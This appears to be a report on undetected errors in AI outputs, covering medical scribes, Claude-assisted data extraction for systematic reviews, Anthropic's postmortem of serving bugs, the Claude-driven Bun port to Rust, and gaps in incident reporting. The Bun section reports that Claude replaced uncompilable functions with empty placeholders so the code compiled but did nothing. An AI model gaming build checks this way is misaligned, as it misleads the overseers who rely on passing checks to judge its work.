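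The doctors checked drafts for their own appointments from memory, typically about four hours later, so they would miss an omission if they had also forgotten the detail. They were volunteers, and most checked fewer than the 20 drafts the researchers had asked for. The study didn't measure how often doctors leave things out when they write notes themselves.

It is also unclear how many errors reached patients' records, because the doctors rated drafts that they could still correct. According to data from the scribe's vendor, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (15%) unedited. If those notes had errors as often as the drafts the doctors rated, about 5% of all notes would have entered the record with an error and no edits. The real share is probably lower, since a correct draft needs no editing. But doctors may also have missed errors in the notes they edited.

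Other studies give very different error rates, partly because they count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an experiment by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of sentences contained fabrications. If errors were independent, 26% of notes with 20 sentences would contain at least one, so this rate is not necessarily lower than 11.5% of notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial at outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen fabrications. This is a share of people, so someone who saw one fabrication in a hundred notes counts the same as someone who saw fifty. *Beyond human ears* adds that some studies count only false statements as hallucinations, while others include omissions.

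In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that their AI scribe cut documentation time by about 30% per visit and let them look at the patient instead of the keyboard. They also report that it turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart medicine, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor would notice either mistake at once, but could more easily miss a wrong dose of the right medicine.

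### Data extraction in systematic reviews

To write a systematic review, researchers read dozens of medical studies and copy details such as the number of patients and the results into a table. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could take over part of this work in six reviews already under way. For 63 studies, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while other people extracted the same data without AI. Assessors who didn't know which method had produced which data then judged 9,341 values.

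| | Claude with human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Values with major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The method with Claude also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently.

Both methods failed mainly by missing values. When they produced a value, it was right about 99% of the time. By the usual definitions of recall and precision, each method missed roughly 15 values for every false one it reported. Checking only the values in the table would therefore reveal few errors.

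The two-point difference in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The published margin of error, ±0.6 points, matches a calculation that treats all 9,341 values as independent. Values from the same study probably aren't independent, so the real margin is likely wider. The difference in major errors is small even compared with the published margins.

The two methods agreed on only 77.2% of the values. If one was right on 91% and the other on 89%, both were right on at least 80%, so in some of the disagreements both answers must have been acceptable. Counting every disagreement as an error would have overestimated the number of mistakes.

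An early version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the reference standard as "enhanced human data extraction". If the people who prepared the standard overlooked something that both methods also missed, the omission wouldn't count as an error. The 91% is for Claude and the human verifier together, so it doesn't show how accurate Claude was alone or how many of its errors the verifier caught.

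In an earlier controlled test, Claude worked without a verifier and got 154 of 160 values right (96.3%), according to a slide presentation from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews. It missed four values, made a rounding error and invented the data for one treatment group. It also exposed several small mistakes in the human extractions. But the test used ten well-written papers on drug trials, and only three of the values were absent from the papers, according to slides on the EPPI Centre's website. Three is too few to estimate how often a model invents a value that a paper doesn't report.

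### Faults in the software that runs a model

A model's output can get worse while the model itself stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three bugs that had degraded Claude's answers since August. The bugs were in the software that sends requests to servers and chooses tokens, and the models' weights had not changed.

From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to these servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

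On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated programs had obvious syntax errors.

**Missing tokens.** A large model runs on many chips at once, and the software has to compare scores from all of them to find the most probable tokens. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because it did some calculations at a higher precision than others and they gave different top tokens. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code, thought they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed another bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. The method sometimes gave completely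 wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

In the earlier invoice example, if the software drops the right price for the lamp, it has to choose the wrong one, even at temperature zero. The output would still be valid JSON, and the same request might return the right price a minute later in a different batch.

Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the drop in quality that users were reporting. The company says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. By a rough calculation, a test could easily have missed the first bug in its early weeks. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points. Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers would lower the score by less than one point, even if all of them failed.

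Anthropic wasn't continuously evaluating the systems that served its customers, where the requests were misrouted. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, so the company didn't begin a full investigation until late August.

Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters, which would catch Thai text in an English answer but not a wrong digit in a price. The postmortem gives the share of requests that went to the wrong servers but not how many answers were wrong as a result, so a company that converted invoices with Claude that August couldn't use these figures to work out how many to recheck.

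### Translating half a million lines of code

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. A port is a large-scale data transformation in which the new program should behave as the old one did. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that porting the 535,496 lines took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing, and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

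Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. One copy wrote the code, and at least two others looked for mistakes. Those reviewers saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, when functions wouldn't compile, Claude was replacing them with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but didn't do its job.

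Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, so it could run on either version. On Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The new version passed every test on six platforms, and Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any. This is much stronger evidence than most users of a data transformation have, but it only confirms the behaviour that someone thought to test.

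By July, the team had found and fixed 19 errors that the port had introduced, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Sumner describes four:

| Mistake in the port | Result |
|---|---|
| Put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release builds | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
| Used a function that rejects an odd number of bytes, where the old one ignored the last byte | Bun crashed on some text |
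| Left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048 | Bun crashed on some projects with very many file names |
| Looked for colour codes in inserted text as well as in the template | The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

Most of the 19 mistakes came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The first didn't show up in debug builds, the versions developers use to look for problems.

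The port also fixed existing bugs. By July, Sumner had counted 128 that occurred in the last Zig version but not in the new one. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed, except that it started faster on Linux. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's applications, had struggled with memory leaks and connections that didn't recover after a pause. It reports that the Rust version handled both perfectly.

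Bun (2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, more than a month after the date Sumner had first given. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, the software developer Piirainen criticises the repeated delays and points to more than 5,000 proposed code changes awaiting a decision. These are reasonable concerns about how the team runs the project, but they don't show how accurate the port was. The number of later fixes doesn't show it either, because *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 fixed issues in October without separating errors in the port from older bugs.

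That release also includes a port of Microsoft's checker for TypeScript code. The port passes all 51,210 of the original's conformance tests, but Sumner writes that such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex. So the team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and ran both checkers on them. Every error message had to match in file, line, column and error code. When the old program still runs, its output can serve as a reference answer for any input, including inputs no test covers, though this comparison would miss a mistake that both programs make.

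### What incident reports leave out

A silent failure enters the record only after someone finds it. The expected number of reported failures is

runs × failure rate × share that someone notices × share of those that someone reports

Suppose a company's log lists ten invoices that a model converted wrongly. If staff notice and report half of all errors, there were probably about 20. If they notice and report one in a hundred, there were probably about 1,000. From the log alone, the company can conclude only that there were at least ten. To calculate a failure rate, it would also need to know how many invoices the model converted. If the log lists 20 errors the next year, the model may have got worse, but the company may also have converted more invoices or checked them more carefully.

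The errors that people report are also biased toward those that are easy to notice. All four of the Bun errors that Sumner describes caused a crash, an error message or a visible misprint. If the port had slightly changed a number instead, the error would have been less likely to reach his list. The foreign characters in Claude's answers and the patient who was having no fun were also easy to notice. Even Panko's students, who were looking for errors, missed more than a third of them.

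A failure also has to be noticed and published before it appears in a public database. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, includes a report on Whisper's invented passages that quotes the researchers who found them. The researchers could find these passages because they had human transcripts to compare with. A patient whose doctor files a wrong transcript may never see it, and a hospital that finds one has no obvious reason to publish it. Few reports about a system may therefore mean that it rarely fails, that few people use it, or that nobody has checked.

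To estimate an error rate, someone has to check a random sample of outputs against the source, including outputs that nobody has complained about. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors at a medical group checked random notes, but they audited their own work. Taylor and colleagues suggest having several reviewers compare the notes with transcripts of the appointments, which could reveal omissions that the doctor had forgotten. This requires accurate transcripts. If they came from the scribe's own speech recogniser, a misheard dose would be the same in the note and the transcript, so it would look correct.
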